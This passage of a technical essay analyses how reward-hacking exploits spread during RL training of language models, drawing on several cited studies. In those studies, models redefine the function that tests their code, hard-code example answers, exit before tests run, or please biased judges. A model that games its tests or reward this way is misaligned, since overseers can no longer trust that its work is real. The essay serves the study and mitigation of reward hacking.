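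Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the takeover, when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. This follows from the definitions, because a reward of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses with a reward of 1. That variance is largest at 50%, and the company defines a takeover as crossing 50% and staying there. The same peak would occur under any growth law, so it can't distinguish between them, and it comes too late to serve as a warning.

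The length of the rise is more useful. "Silver" went from almost zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. If it started at 0.3% in the 58-step run, the climb from 5% to 50% should have taken 4 steps under the plain gradient, 13 under the 3/2-power law and 29 under logistic growth. The measured rise again falls between the 3/2-power and logistic predictions.

### Biased judges

In rubric-based training, a second language model, the judge, scores each response against a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge known biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the response itself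 and a fixed layout.

Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to a takeover, which began between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, which rewarded a friendly closing in instruction following and a fixed layout in medical answers, the feature never became common. Wang and colleagues suspect it was too rare in those runs.

The onset was generally earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. An odds ratio over the first 60 steps measures this tendency, with values below 1 meaning that the feature was less common in successful responses. The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets, at steps 478 and 460. The three earliest onsets had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. The growth laws explain this pattern through the feature's total reward gap, which is the bonus plus the difference in task score between responses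 with and without the feature. The gap is smaller for a feature that tends to appear in worse responses.

The run that rewarded particular words in medical answers allows a test of the curve's shape. The feature's prevalence reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The two halves of that climb are too short to tell the laws apart, but the wait before it is informative. Extending each law backward from the climb gives the prevalence at which the run must have started:

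| Growth law | Implied prevalence at step 0 |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.002% |
| 3/2-power law | 0.75% |
| Plain gradient | 2.4% |

The logistic figure of one response in 40,000 is hard to believe, because Wang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.78 for the first 30 steps, and a feature that rare would have given them almost no data to calculate it from. Growth in log-odds must therefore have been slower early in the run than during the climb.

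Wang and colleagues repeated this run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. If the bonus is most of the reward gap, the exploit should grow 3.3 times as fast with the larger bonus under the plain gradient. The time to reach 20% fell from 139 steps to 80, a factor of 1.7, and the climb from 20% to 60% shortened from 29 steps to 20. With the fixed layout in instruction following, the climb from 20% to 30% took between 140 and 143 steps at every bonus size. They attribute that slow climb to the layout's difficulty, since the model produced it only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

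Normalization and Adam would produce such a weak dependence on the bonus. The measurements probably overstate even this effect, because prevalence is the feature's share among responses with a total score of at least 0.99. With a bonus of 1.0, every response that earns the bonus passes that threshold, however bad it is otherwise.

### Predicting the onset from smaller runs

A single run per setting can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 GRPO runs under 33 settings, with more than 19 million responses. The runs trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing coding interviews. In most runs, the model could cheat by defining its own version of the function that tested its code. In the rest, it could hard-code the answers to the examples shown in the problem.

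They used some of the runs to fit a simulator, also called SimHack, that predicts when half of all responses will use the exploit. For each problem, it tracks the log-odds of a correct response and of an exploit, both measured against all other outcomes. The starting values come from sampling the untrained model, and the simulator models only the change since then, written here as x. At each step it calculates

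g = A·x + b

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

x ← x + ρm

The additive term b moves a behavior's log-odds regardless of how much they have already changed. The multiplicative term A·x is proportional to the change training has already made, so it can make a rising behavior rise faster. The average m corresponds to Adam's momentum, and ρ varies with the learning rate.

The simulator computes both A and b from the responses sampled in the current batch. It weights each correct or exploiting response by its group-normalized reward, as GRPO does. It then multiplies that weight by fitted coefficients that measure how strongly the response affects each behavior on each training problem. An exploiting response to one problem can therefore raise the log-odds of the exploit on a problem where the model has never tried it.

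After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues used it to predict runs of the larger model in eight new settings. They trained the larger model ten times in each setting and randomly split those runs into two groups of five, using one as the target and the other as a second predictor. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while the median of the five predictor runs was off by 23.5%.

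The test's design accounts for part of the simulator's lead over five real runs. If the researchers had used averages instead of medians, the two halves of a fixed set of ten runs would lie exactly twice as far from each other as either lies from the average of all ten. Even a predictor that knew the ten-run average would then have had an error of about 12%, so the simulator is about as accurate as this test can register. One of the eight settings, with a lower learning rate, shows an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because most of its runs never reached 50%, in which case the researchers record the last step as the onset. Without this setting, the errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

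The 23.5% measures chance variation. Two sets of five runs with identical settings typically differ by about a quarter in when the exploit takes over. Most of Prime Intellect's rows come from one run each, so their results could easily vary by that much.

The exploit's onset came earlier with more responses per problem. Raising the group size from 16 to 64 with 16 problems per step also raises the batch from 256 responses to 1,024, so either change could explain the earlier onset. For a rare exploit, group normalization makes the expected push toward it about twice as strong at the larger group size, and Adam strengthens the push by a similar factor because the batch is larger. Without either, the average push would grow by only 5%. The result is therefore evidence against the plain gradient as the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the effects of normalization and Adam.

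Deng and colleagues also found that the starting rate alone doesn't determine the onset. Some models that cheated more before training took substantially longer to be taken over. This is consistent with the growth laws, in which the starting share is only one input. The order of the training problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier takeover than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped together, and correct answers competed only weakly with the exploit there. The researchers used the simulator to help design four orders, which delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orders.

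In the runs with visible examples, programs that passed only those examples were most often genuine but faulty attempts at a solution. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer but eventually dominated. According to the fitted coefficients, hard-coding and similar shortcuts on a few problems had an especially strong effect on all the other problems.

### From one prompt to many

The growth laws use a single share for the exploit, but in practice its share differs from prompt to prompt. If successes didn't carry over between prompts at all, the exploit would have to grow separately on each of the 992 problems, starting from its initial share on that problem. Each step uses 16 problems, so each problem comes up once every 62 steps and then supplies a sixteenth of the update.

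Now suppose that a success on any prompt raises the exploit's log-odds equally on all of them. Every prompt then moves by the same amount u, so zᵢ(t) = zᵢ(0) + u(t), and u rises at the average of the pushes from the individual prompts. Under the plain gradient or GRPO, the push from a rare exploit is proportional to its share, so

du/dt = a·p̄,

where p̄ is the exploit's average share over all prompts and a is a constant. The early growth law keeps its form, with the average share in place of p. If all prompts start equal and the learning rate is fixed, growth is 992 times as fast as without any carryover.

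The later part of the curve changes more. If half the prompts start at 1% and the other half at 0.01%, the first group is nearly saturated before the second begins to rise. Raising the average share from 10% to 90% then requires a log-odds increase of 7.4, compared with 4.4 if all prompts start equal. Differences between prompts therefore make the rise look more gradual than any one-prompt law predicts, which may be one reason the measured rises are longer than the plain gradient's.

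In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) provide evidence that carryover between problems is strong. They built the test-function loophole that Deng and colleagues later used, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on batches of 256 responses, 16 per problem. The untrained model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of responses, but the exploit took over within about 80 to 100 steps. If the training set had the 992 problems of the later versions, the model would have seen each problem at most twice by then. At the starting rate, the 32 responses from two passes over a problem would have about a 3% chance of including any attempt. Yet the trained models cheated on about 79% of a separate set of problems not used in training. Nearly all of the growth on any one problem must have come from successes on others.

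### Growth per step and the clipping limit

The exploit in *Steering RL Training* grew more slowly, on average, than PPO's clip usually allows for a single-token exploit. At the usual limit of 20% growth per batch, a single-token exploit would need at least 35 batches to go from 0.09% to 50%. The exploit in the paper took two to three times as long, growing by an average of 6.5% to 8% per step.

Growth could have exceeded the limit at times even with an average that low. If the takeover came at step 90, the fastest growth would be 8% per step under the logistic law, 27% under the 3/2-power law and more than sixfold under the plain gradient. Clipping could have slowed the middle of the curve under either of the last two. However, the researchers describe their training in the 2026 version of the experiment as on-policy, which normally means one update per fresh batch and therefore no clipping.

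The planted keywords grew faster. "Forgotten" increased by an average of 18% per step and "midnight" by 21%, close to the 20% clipping limit. This could be a coincidence, but it weakens the case for logistic growth among the common words, because growth at the clipping limit is also exponential. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many updates it made per batch, so the two explanations can't be distinguished. The clip can't have been the main obstacle for the rare words, because "copper" would have needed only 28 steps at the limit, and it took 45.

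Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, logged the probability ratios that would answer such questions but don't report the values. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they set out to reproduce an Anthropic study with open models. They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models with DAPO on competitive programming problems that the models could pass by cheating, for example by exiting the program before the tests ran. Generation ran one step ahead of training, which makes the clip tighter.

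Raising the upper clipping limit may help models learn exploits. In some runs, the models learned about the exploits only from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention them. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get these models to cheat, so they raised both the upper clip width and the group size. The Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not. Because the two settings changed together, and larger groups alone would help a rare exploit, we can't tell from these runs how much the looser clip contributed.

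### Runs that level off or reverse

Every two-behavior law without a divergence penalty ends in a complete takeover. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that easier training problems can prevent one. They trained ten models on each of several sets of problems, with group normalization and a weak divergence penalty, and counted a model as cheating if its exploits outnumbered its correct answers. All ten models trained on the hard set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, ended up cheating, compared with six of the ten trained on the easy set, where it solved 49%.

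The exploit also took over about 70 steps later on the easy problems, where the reward gap is smaller. If takeovers on the hard set came at about step 90, as in the first version of the experiment, the smaller gap should delay takeover by about 50 steps under the plain gradient, about 85 under large-group normalization, and almost none under Adam with a separate parameter for the exploit. The measured delay lies between the first two predictions. This check is rough because it treats all problems in a set as equally hard and ignores the improvement in honest attempts during training.

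That improvement could have nearly closed the reward gap before the exploit became common, which may explain why four models never switched. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 steps to 800 and found almost no change in the rate of cheating, so they conclude that training had converged. But their learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it toward zero by the end of a run. If the extension continued at that low rate, the exploit had little opportunity to grow, and the result would be weak evidence about 800-step runs with a constant learning rate.

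They also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. The first 50 or so exploits then received smaller advantages, because other responses in their groups scored higher. The models discovered the exploit at about the same time as they did without partial credit. They took slightly longer to adopt it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The direction of this difference is consistent with the growth laws, in which advantage size affects amplification but not discovery.

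In several long runs by Golechha and colleagues, the exploit spread, the reward then collapsed to nearly zero, and the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation for this and say it may be a training failure. None of the growth laws allows such a reversal while the exploit still earns more reward than the alternatives, so something the laws leave out must have caused the collapse, such as an unstable update that damaged the model's ability to write working code.

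Published curves also leave out many runs in which no takeover occurred. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* made so little progress with reinforcement learning that it switched to fine-tuning models on 371 examples of known exploits. The growth rates measured elsewhere come from environments that researchers built or adjusted until cheating appeared, so those rates probably overstate how quickly a typical exploit spreads.

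### The missing controlled experiment

None of the five groups that measured takeovers varied the clipping, the normalization or the optimizer on its own. Deng and colleagues varied the model, the order of problems, the number of responses, the learning rate and the divergence penalty, but they used GRPO and AdamW throughout. Their simulator has the normalization built in, so its accuracy is not evidence of what would happen without normalization.

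The experiment would need only about 270 GPU-hours for ten runs with division by the group's standard deviation and ten without, since a run with the smaller model takes about 13. At a group size of 16, removing the division should delay a rare exploit about fourfold if the optimizer uses a fixed learning rate. With Adam, removing it should make almost no difference if the exploit has parameters of its own. Ten runs in each condition would be enough to distinguish these predictions, even with chance variation of about a quarter between sets of five runs.
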